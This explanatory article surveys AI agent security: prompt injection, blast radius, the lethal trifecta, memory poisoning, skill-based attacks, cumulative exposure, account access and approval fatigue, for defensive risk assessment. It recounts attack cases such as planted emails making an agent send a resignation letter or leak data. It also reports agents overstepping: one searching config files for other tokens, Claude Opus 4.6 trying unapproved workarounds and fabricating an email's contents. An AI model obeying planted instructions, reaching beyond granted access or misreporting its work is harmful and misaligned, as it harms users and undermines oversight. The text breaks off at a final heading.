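# Why AI agents become harder to secure as they act more on their own, and how the remaining risk is measured

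## What are AI agents, attack surfaces and residual risk?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task for a user over several steps. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent pairs the model with software that acts on that text, so the system can search the web, edit files, run code or send messages from a person's account. This creates a security problem because the agent reads material that strangers wrote and acts with its user's permissions. Someone who can mislead the agent may be able to use those permissions without breaking into the account.

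The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working description close to the one above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses on the components. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for discretionary actions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, focuses more on who decides. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following a fixed script. These definitions emphasize different aspects of the same arrangement, and the choice between them makes little difference.

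NIST asked agent developers, deployers and security researchers for comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. These findings are the professional opinions of people who chose to respond, not measurements. The reasons for these opinions are easiest to see in how an agent runs.

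### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It passes content to the model, runs the model's tool calls and keeps its memory. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It produces a structured request that names a tool and specifies the inputs, and other software runs the tool.

An email assistant might have one tool that reads its user's inbox and another that sends messages. The user might ask it to find out when Thursday's supplier meeting starts and tell a colleague.

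1. The harness gives the model the user's request, together with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the two tools.
2. The model responds with a request to search the inbox for messages about the meeting.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the text of the matching emails to the conversation.
4. The model receives the whole conversation again, emails included, and responds with a request to send the colleague a message giving the time.
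5. The harness sends the message and reports that it went through. The model has no further tool to call, so it writes a closing answer to the user and the loop ends.

Step 4 matters most for security because the result of a tool call comes back as more content, and the model picks its next action based on everything in its context, including text written by people the user has never met. The harness then runs whatever the model requests, unless someone has built in a check. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can get into agent systems, recommends that engineers treat the model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before executing anything.

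A chatbot with no tools can also be fooled, but the damage is limited to bad text. It can describe sending an email, but it needs a tool to send one.

### Prompt injection

Suppose a stranger sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to an outside address. (The Frontier Model Forum uses this example.) The user may never open the email, but the assistant reads it because it turned up in a search. If the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, it will use its next tool call to carry out the stranger's request.

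In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in what an agent reads. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system as a user, and indirect when they sit in outside content such as a web page, a document or an email. For an email assistant with a single user, direct injection is a fairly minor worry because the user would be attacking their own inbox. But anyone who knows the user's address can attempt indirect injection by sending an email.

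Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in emails, and this helps, but it does not create a firm boundary. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. SQL is a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text into, say, a name field on a web form, and the database executes it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so that the engine never interprets the text as a command, whatever it contains.

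A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it processes them all the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to give priority to legitimate instructions, or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a separation on a technology that lacks it. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

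David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The email assistant fits this description because it can read the inbox and the stranger cannot. Engineers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem in models.

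This argument is based on how models work. It rules out a certain kind of guarantee but does not show how often attacks succeed. A model could lack any firm boundary and still ignore nearly every planted instruction. How often it fails has to be tested, and testers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The argument also applies only to the model, not the whole agent. Ordinary code in the harness can block mail to unknown addresses, and no wording in an email will change that code. David C's own advice is to put most of the design effort into protections of this kind.

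### Attack surface, blast radius and threat model

Most of the vocabulary that security engineers used before agents existed still applies. NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or take data out. For an agent, this means all the places through which an attacker can influence it. The email assistant's attack surface is mostly the inbox: message bodies, subject lines, attachments if the assistant opens them, and the quoted text in a trusted colleague's reply, which may have been written by someone else. If the harness stores notes between sessions, they are also part of the attack surface, because a planted instruction can be saved in the notes and reach the assistant later.

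Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do if it were misled, given its access. David C suggests estimating it by assuming the attacker has the agent's tools directly and considering the worst that could happen. Here, the attacker would be a stranger who can read the whole inbox and write to anyone in the user's name. A model that is very hard to fool has the same blast radius as one that is easy to fool if both have full access to the inbox.

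The two quantities can grow separately. Anthropic ties the number of entry points to how open an agent's environment is, and the damage an attacker can do to the number of tools. They can also shrink separately, as the remedies that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for its email case show:

- If the assistant handles only messages from trusted senders, its attack surface shrinks. It does not vanish, because an attacker may take over a trusted sender's account.
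- If the assistant can open only part of the inbox, the blast radius shrinks, since there is less to steal.
- If it can write only to approved recipients, the blast radius shrinks again. A planted instruction may still fool the model, but the stolen messages cannot go straight to the attacker.

All three are safeguards, meaning anything inside or outside the model that prevents, detects or limits a harmful action. Training a model to resist planted instructions is also a safeguard. All three also have drawbacks. For example, an assistant that cannot write to new people cannot answer a new customer, and the Forum concedes that limits of this kind may make an agent less useful.

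How well a safeguard performs depends on whom it has to stop. A test's threat model is its set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can reach and can try. Dehghantanha sorts attackers into five classes: outsiders who interact with the agent directly, people who control content it might read, people who tamper with the components it depends on, insiders, and people who have taken over a service it relies on. The stranger with the email is in the second class and doesn't need an account on the system.

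Even within that class, test results depend heavily on what the testers assume about the attacker. One tester might assume a stranger who sends a single email and never learns what happened to it, while another assumes a stranger who has a copy of the same assistant and can practice on it for a week before sending anything. The same assistant could look safe in the first test and poor in the second. A statement that an agent "resists prompt injection" therefore means little until the reader knows which attacker the testers assumed.

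### Harm with no attacker

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by going beyond what its user meant. Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell everyone that the supplier meeting has moved. The assistant replies to the full thread, which includes the supplier, and the reply quotes an internal discussion of how much the company is willing to pay.

Anthropic treats the risk that an agent misreads what its user wants as separate from prompt injection, and expects both risks to intensify as businesses hand agents more consequential work. In its example, an agent is filing travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap that the agent doesn't know. The agent can stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, or it can carry on without asking. If it always carries on, it will sometimes misread its user, but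 if it stops at every doubt, it gives up most of the autonomy that made it useful. No rule for when to ask avoids both problems, at least while users leave so much unsaid.

NIST also has a separate category for this kind of harm, covering models that no one has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. One of its examples is specification gaming, where a model meets the literal terms of a goal but not its intent. NIST classifies tampering with a model before release, by poisoning its training data or building in a hidden trigger, separately because it involves an attacker.

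A filter that catches hostile emails would not have stopped the mistaken reply to the supplier, because no hostile email was involved. Blast radius applies in both cases, because the assistant has the same access whether an attacker misleads it or it makes a mistake on its own. So requiring the user to confirm every message to an outside address guards against both attacks and mistakes, provided the user reads each message before confirming it.

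People who direct agents to break into other people's systems pose a different problem, because the agent does what its user wants and the victim is a third party. NIST's request and the Frontier Model Forum's brief both treat this separately from the security of agents.

### Risk before and after safeguards

NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* predates commercial email agents, but its definitions fit them. Risk typically depends on how much harm an event would cause and how likely the event is. NIST splits that likelihood into the chance that someone attempts an attack (or that an accident occurs) and the chance that the attempt or accident then causes harm. Assessors estimate the chance of an attempted attack from the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets, and the chance of an accident from past records and other data. Each estimate covers a stated period,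 such as the next year.

NIST defines *inherent risk* as the risk to an organisation when management has taken no direct or focused action to reduce its severity, and *residual risk* as the portion that remains once security measures are in place. In the terms of the 2012 guide, residual risk is the likelihood and impact of harm given how well the safeguards actually work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers send a company's AI assistants 200 emails a year containing planted instructions, the assistants obey 5% of them, and each resulting leak costs $10,000. Without safeguards, the company has 10 leaks a year, costing $100,000. A detector that lowers the rate to 1% reduces this to 2 leaks and $20,000. If the company also restricts the assistants to a list of approved recipients, a misdirected message stays inside the company and costs $500 to clear up, so the residual risk falls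 to about $1,000 a year. If attackers then send ten times as many emails, the residual risk rises to $10,000, even though the assistants haven't changed.

Multiplying the factors is only one way to combine them, and NIST's guide does not prescribe a formula. But the example shows why an attack success rate alone does not measure risk. The rate helps estimate the chance that an attempt leads to harm, but not how many attempts there will be or how much harm each success would cause.

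The figure for risk before safeguards is also uncertain. When a company buys an email assistant, the developer may already have trained the model to resist planted instructions, and the company has no untrained version to compare it with. What counts as "before safeguards" is therefore partly a matter of convention. David C advises basing decisions on the residual risk, which is the risk the company actually faces, and says that a system that cannot tolerate it may not be a good use for a language model.

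Residual risk also changes over time. NIST treats every risk assessment as valid only for a limited period, because systems and their surroundings change, and because attackers who notice a safeguard change their targets or methods to get around it. If an email assistant gains access to a calendar and a shared drive in March, a February estimate of its residual risk no longer applies.

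## Why do more tools and longer runs make an agent harder to secure?

Most new tools create more ways to attack an agent and increase the damage a successful attack can do. Longer runs add to the risk because the agent reads and does more before anyone checks the result. The evidence that extra tools increase risk is fairly strong, but the evidence for longer runs is more mixed. Some newer models also resist planted instructions far better than older ones.

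Suppose the email assistant's user gives it web browsing and document search, then tools that change things, then third-party add-ons, then a memory, and finally other agents to work with.

### Reading and acting

An attacker needs the user's address to reach an assistant whose only tool is email. Once the assistant can browse, an attacker can also put instructions on a web page and wait for agents to visit. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report on the model's testing) that one planted instruction in a public page or shared document could compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim.

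Document search gives attackers a slower way to influence an agent. Many agents look up files in an index and add the closest matches to the model's context. Someone who can add files to the collection can plant one for a later search to find. According to Dehghantanha, a few planted documents can steer an agent's answers, and the damage may go unnoticed until a user asks a question that retrieves those documents.

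An attacker can do more than mislead the reader only if the agent also has a tool that can take actions. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant. A user asks it to find a popular software project and set it up. As part of that job, the assistant downloads a project and reads its introductory file, where an attacker has left an instruction to fetch and run another program. If the assistant follows the instruction, its command-line tool runs the attacker's program.

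To judge how much risk a tool adds, the Frontier Model Forum lists three things to check: what data the tool can reach, what it can change, and whether it can communicate outside the system. A tool that reads a calendar scores low on the last two, while a command line with internet access scores high on all three.

Small errors can also grow over several steps. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety and security, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a minor early error can lead to high-impact actions, because plans, search results and tool calls all feed into what the agent does next. For instance, an assistant might copy a supplier's bank details from a forged page in its second step and put them into a payment request in its ninth, when they look like part of its own work.

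### Third-party tools

Users often install tools that other people wrote. These include connectors to outside services and "skills", which are packages of instructions, code and other files for a particular job. A compromised tool can run malicious code, and the output it returns to the model can carry a prompt injection.

In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-source agents with skills written by the researchers, each containing a unique marker. They counted a flaw only if the marker reached a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and they also observed a harmful effect. They confirmed 104 flaws, of which 49 allowed an attacker to run commands, 27 exposed files and 22 let the attacker alter files.

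They then removed the skills and pasted the same text into an ordinary user message, and only 33 of the 104 flaws still worked. Some harnesses had been presenting installed skills to the model as guidance to follow, which they didn't do with ordinary messages. So the way a harness delivers outside text can matter as much as what the text says.

Approval settings only partly helped. The eight agents that had them accounted for 89 of the flaws, and 31 of those could still be exploited under the strictest settings that the researchers could use. This happened either because the agent reached the operation without going through the approval check or because the policy didn't cover the operation.

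Wang and colleagues also ran 633 real skills from public collections and official repositories. In about a quarter of the test runs, content from the skill travelled along one of the vulnerable paths. Ordinary use therefore regularly involves paths that a malicious skill could use to do damage, though this doesn't mean the skills tested were malicious. All of these tests used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A more resistant model might have refused some of the harmful steps, but it would not fix a missing approval check.

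### Memory and other agents

An agent's memory can carry a planted instruction into later runs. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, a benchmark of 644 test cases for attacks that unfold over many steps, describe how memory poisoning works:

1. The agent reads routine content, such as an email or a product page, that contains hidden text posing as a note about the user's preferences.
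2. The memory system stores the note as if it were a fact about the user.
3. In a later task, the agent retrieves the false preference and takes it as a reason to skip a precaution.

In one example, a user asks an agent to post the lines of a text file online. The false memories suggest that the user prefers automatic uploads, so the agent posts everything, including a Social Security number. The attacker plays no part in that exchange. A filter that checked the day's incoming messages would find nothing wrong, and deleting the original email would not remove the false memories.

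Planted text can also spread from one agent to another. If the email assistant passes a summary to a colleague's scheduling agent, an instruction planted in the summary arrives from a trusted source, and the scheduling agent may have tools that the email assistant lacks. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, raised this kind of spread in its response to NIST's request for comments. It also warned that agents built on the same model may fail together, and that monitoring each agent separately can miss harm that arises from their interaction. These warnings don't include measurements of how often such problems occur.

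The worry about shared failures has some indirect support. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The organisers later reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks on the weakest models mostly failed against the strongest. If attacks carry over this well between models from different companies, then in a large group of agents running the same model, differences between the agents probably offer little protection.

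### The lethal trifecta

Some combinations of powers are worse than others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", singles out three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He argues that an agent with all three gives an attacker everything needed to steal data: something worth taking, a way to reach the model, and a route out.

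The email assistant has all three from the start. Removing any one of these blocks theft by a planted instruction, but other harms remain.

| Power removed | What the assistant can still do | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Read strangers' mail and send messages from a mailbox with nothing sensitive in it | A planted instruction could make it send fraudulent messages in the user's name |
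| Untrusted content | Read private files and send messages, but read only text that the user wrote or checked | It could misread the user and send a confidential file to the wrong person |
| A way to send data out | Read, sort and summarise all mail | A planted instruction could make it hide or delete messages, or mislead the user |

Dziemian and colleagues tested a case like the one in the last row. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack doesn't send data anywhere, but the user misses the deadline.

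It is also hard to stop an agent from leaking data. Removing its tools for sending messages is not enough, because a tool that loads an image from the web can pass information to whoever runs the server, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A poisoned guide on a web page, which the agent read through its browser, led it to collect credentials from the user's workspace and leak them through the same browser.

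The trifecta identifies agents through which a successful attack could cause harm, even if few attacks succeed. Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three powers is too strong as a general statement about current models. In the competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, even though participants could see much more of the agent's situation than a real attacker normally would.

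### Cumulative exposure

Even a low success rate can add up. *Exposure* here means one occasion on which an agent reads a planted instruction, and *p* is the chance that the instruction succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the agent has n exposures, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 10% over 100 exposures, about 63% over 1,000, and over 99.99% over 10,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 exposures, p would have to be about one in 100,000. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, also says that moderate attack success rates turn into a substantial risk as agents act on their own more often.

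The formula assumes that exposures are independent and that p stays constant, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Suppose half of all agents are immune to a certain attack and the other half fall for it 0.2% of the time. The average p is still 0.1%, but if each agent has 1,000 exposures, only about 43% of all agents will be successfully attacked at least once. The formula overstates this share because repeated attempts never succeed against the immune half.

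Anthropic's browser tests show the same effect. An automated attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting), 6.4% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 48% of scenarios. The actual figure was 19%, presumably because the successes clustered in the scenarios where the model was weakest.

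The formula can underestimate the risk if p rises as attackers learn which approaches work and reuse them. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the average success rate was fairly steady. For several models, however, successes rose faster for a while, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy. The formula shows why a 0.1% rate is not negligible, but it isn't a forecast for any particular agent.

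### Longer runs

A longer run usually means more exposures, which is the simplest reason to expect more risk. It may also make the attack surface harder to identify in advance. *AgentDoG2* (2026), which presents a framework for improving the safety of agents on long tasks, argues that the surface changes during a task because what the agent has already found determines what it reads next. A tester who tries to list every input before the run starts will therefore miss some.

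Long runs also let an attacker work gradually. Jiang and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose user wants the cheapest suitable product. An attacker plants small remarks that favour one brand in product descriptions and search results. No single remark looks like an attack, but together they can shift what the agent is shopping for.

Experiments on length itself have given mixed results. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, moved the same planted instruction to different points in 20 short tasks, using the older model GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the instruction was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none in the fourth or fifth. However, in most of the runs with a later instruction, the agent finished before reaching it. When the instruction was in the second result, only seven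 of the 20 runs got that far, and the attack succeeded in four of those. These numbers are too small to show whether the model itself became more resistant. An instruction can mislead an agent only if the agent reads it, and an agent with a longer task will read more.

*AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark, reports that attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded most often in runs of about six steps, and less often in shorter or longer ones. The agent also became much worse at its user's tasks as they got longer, completing every two-step task but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps. An agent that loses track of its user's task might also lose track of the attacker's, which would explain why fewer attacks succeeded in longer runs. If so, the protection is accidental and will weaken as models get better at long tasks.

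### The same model in different environments

An agent that resists attacks well in one setting can be vulnerable in another. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports such a difference for the model with extended thinking. In a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapted its attempts never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each goal and no safeguards beyond the model itself. On a graphical desktop, where the model looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals.

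The two tests used different attackers, so their results don't show that desktops are more dangerous than coding tools. An earlier version of the desktop test had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic obtained a stronger attacker. With the original attacker, attacks on Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also succeeded 0% of the time on the desktop. Anthropic says the harder test used a simplified scenario in which the model could always find the planted text, so attacks would probably succeed less often in real use.

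Agents can be vulnerable in coding environments too. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, 31.6% of single attack attempts succeeded in the coding test, compared with 19.0% on the desktop. The competition gives a somewhat fairer comparison, since participants attacked agents in every setting under the same rules. There, 4.82% of attempts succeeded against agents using text-based tools, 3.13% against agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Even this ranking is rough, because participants could choose which settings to focus on. The environment matters, but no environment is worst for every model.

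Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, has improved on the Opus 4.6 desktop figures. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the newer model, reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time on desktops, about a fortieth of the Opus 4.6 rate.

### Does autonomy add risk by itself?

Agents that act more independently usually also have more tools, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them harder to secure. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 508 attack cases on each of six models, holding the tools and attacks fixed and changing only how many earlier approvals the harness kept. The more approvals it kept, the more the agent could do without asking.

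With no remembered approvals, no attack succeeded. After 64 harmless earlier tasks, the success rate per case had risen to 27.9% for GPT-4.1 and 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers split each rate into three parts: how often the model attempted the harmful action, how often the harness let an attempt through without asking, and how often the action then achieved the attacker's goal. For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, that gives:

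0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 ≈ 0.279

GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action nearly as often at the start, in 36.8% of cases. The middle number rose from zero to 99.5% because the harness stopped obstructing the model, which had not become much easier to deceive.

So autonomy can add risk without any new tools, at least when it means acting without asking. The starting figure of zero slightly understates the risk, because the test counted every request for approval as a successful block, whereas a real user might click "yes". The effect also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in only 0.2% of cases, and no attack on it succeeded, however many approvals the harness remembered.

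However, an agent doesn't need much autonomy to be at risk. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose private data through a specially crafted email, without the user clicking on it. This was possible because Copilot had access to both private data and emails from strangers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) puts EchoLeak in the "assistant" category because Copilot was answering a user's request and had no ongoing task of its own.

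### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models are sometimes better at resisting attacks, but general ability doesn't predict resistance well. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly more resistant, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31), and with so few models it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

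The pattern is clearer within a single company's models. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Newer generations have also improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate within 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. But developers make new models more capable and also train them to resist attacks, so these gains don't show that capability alone is responsible. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more.

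Heavier use can also cancel out better resistance to attacks. If the chance of an attack succeeding per exposure falls from 0.1% to 0.01% while the number of exposures rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance of at least one success stays at about 63%. Whether this happens depends on how much more work people give agents as they come to trust them.

A model that resists prompt injection may still take unauthorized actions on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on most of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, but on desktop tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, it was more likely than earlier models to try workarounds nobody had approved, even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked in one test to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the model sometimes made up the contents and sent the email anyway.

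## What changes when an agent uses a person's accounts and asks less often?

An agent using a person's accounts can do much of what that person can do there, and the services it contacts often can't distinguish its actions from the user's. If it also stops asking for approval, the user loses a chance to catch attacks and mistakes. The loss is smaller if the user wasn't reading the requests carefully, and the evidence suggests many people barely read them.

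### How an agent gets access

The simplest way for an agent to use a person's accounts is through a browser in which that person has already signed in. At sign-in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so that the site treats the request as the user's own. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor, such as a code from a phone.

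Agents that connect to a service without a browser usually use an access token. Under OAuth, the most common standard for this, the user signs in and agrees to a list of permissions, and the service issues a token that carries them. A token can be narrow, for example letting an agent read a calendar for an hour but not change it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that OAuth works well for simple cases, such as a company's agent using the company's own tools, but may fall short when agents work unattended or across organisations. Agents that click through web pages bypass these controls, because a browser session normally allows everything the user can do on the site.

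An agent can also find passwords and keys stored in files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a sign-in error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Any token it found might have been meant for a different job. An agent may therefore be able to reach accounts that the user never deliberately connected.

### The confused deputy

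OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a successful attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser at the time. OpenAI's automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and sent the resignation letter.

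A mail provider would have little reason to block that letter. It came from the user's account, in a session the user had opened, and went to someone the user might well write to. A stronger password would not have helped, because the user had already signed in.

David C's description of language models as "confusable deputies" refers to a much older case of the same problem. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

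1. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a protected directory. The operators had given it permission to write files there.
2. Users could ask the compiler to save debugging output, and they chose the name of the file.
3. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the protected directory.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

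According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the operators and the user but could not indicate which it was using. The code for saving debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when the operators gave the compiler the extra permission. An agent can likewise become unsafe when a user connects a new account, even if the model and the harness do not change.

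Hardy's solution was to use *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to overwrite it by typing its name.

Capabilities can limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its model any harder to confuse. Tymshare's programmers could specify in advance which capability the compiler should use for each file, whereas an agent's model chooses as it works, while reading text that strangers wrote.

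### Logged out, logged in to one site, or logged in everywhere

Users can limit the damage by choosing which accounts an agent can use.

| Setting | What a misled agent could reach | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Logged out | Public pages, plus anything the user typed in or connected separately | Tasks that need an account, such as checking an order or paying a bill |
| Logged in to one site | Most of what the user can see and do on that site | Tasks that span several accounts, and some time spent signing in |
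| Logged in everywhere | Every account open in the browser, unless the harness blocks some sites | Very little convenience, but most of the protection |

In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent did not use existing cookies and did not sign in to any account without the user's specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. OpenAI has since retired Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), but its newer products offer a similar range of choices.

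One of them is a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. When OpenAI launched it in the summer of 2026, it worked only on public pages. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests using it to check restaurant availability or find flights, and says that tasks stop if a site requires a sign-in or payment. But the agent could also use connected apps. For instance, it could find a parcel's details in the user's email and enter them on a public tracking page. So an agent with a logged-out browser can still have access to private data, and if it can also fill in public forms, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

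OpenAI added sign-in to the cloud browser on 25 August. Notebookcheck reports that users type their passwords into a form that the model cannot see, but that the browser stays signed in for later tasks. Someone who signs in to one new site each week may soon give the agent access to several accounts at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page advises users to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions, which means they have to sign in again next time.

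MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that signing in didn't work at all for the reviewer in Safari on a Mac, and that some sites' security measures blocked the login. Signing in worked better on an iPhone, and the agent then collected the data the reviewer wanted.

An agent working in the user's own browser avoids most of this trouble. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lets an agent use the user's existing Chrome sessions. By default, it asks before using each new website, and OpenAI labels the setting that turns off these questions "Elevated Risk". A careful user can allow one site at a time, but this is less safe than using a separate browser signed in to only one site. Chrome may also hold a cookie for the user's bank, and the harness then has to keep the agent away from it.

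A misled agent could also do more damage on some sites than on others. Email accounts are particularly risky to share because many other services send password-reset links to them.

OpenAI recommends using the logged-out mode when a task doesn't need the user's accounts, and signing in only to specific sites when it does. It also recommends narrow instructions, and warns against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. With narrow instructions, though, the user has to decide what needs doing before the agent has read anything, which defeats the purpose of asking it to sort an inbox. They also aren't a reliable defence, since the user in the resignation example had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

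### What a confirmation request can catch

OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. A user who asked for an out-of-office reply will probably refuse if the agent asks to send a resignation letter instead.

Asking the user to confirm an action works less well when the action looks right but is based on false information. If an agent has copied a supplier's bank details from a forged page, the confirmation request may show the correct supplier and amount next to an account number that the user has no reason to question. A confirmation request also can't reveal something the agent left out, such as an urgent email missing from a summary.

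Approving a plan at the start lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent does any work, but the agent may read a planted instruction afterwards. Permission to use a website also doesn't settle what the agent should do there. OpenAI's cloud browser therefore asks separately about bookings and payments, even on sites the user has approved.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. It first reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

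A perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous, so these percentages don't prove that users are careless. Testing whether people notice dangerous requests requires showing them some.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

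The setting may have made the testers less careful, because they had less to lose than on their own projects, or more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people as they tired. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it published the study when it replaced most of these prompts with an automated check by default. Even if the true catch rate were twice as high, approval would still look like a weak safeguard.

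Suppose a company would have 10 leaks a year without human approval, and it then requires staff to approve each message that could cause one. If staff caught 13.6% of the messages that would cause a leak, the company would still average about 8.6 leaks a year. If they caught 5%, it would average 9.5. A risk assessment that assumed approval stopped every leak would badly understate the remaining risk.

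Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and almost all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically any code.

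People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The plan rejections suggest that people still read at least some of what the agent shows them. They don't show that people would spot an attack in a plan, because many were probably about how to do the work, not whether it was safe.

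### How much autonomy users grant

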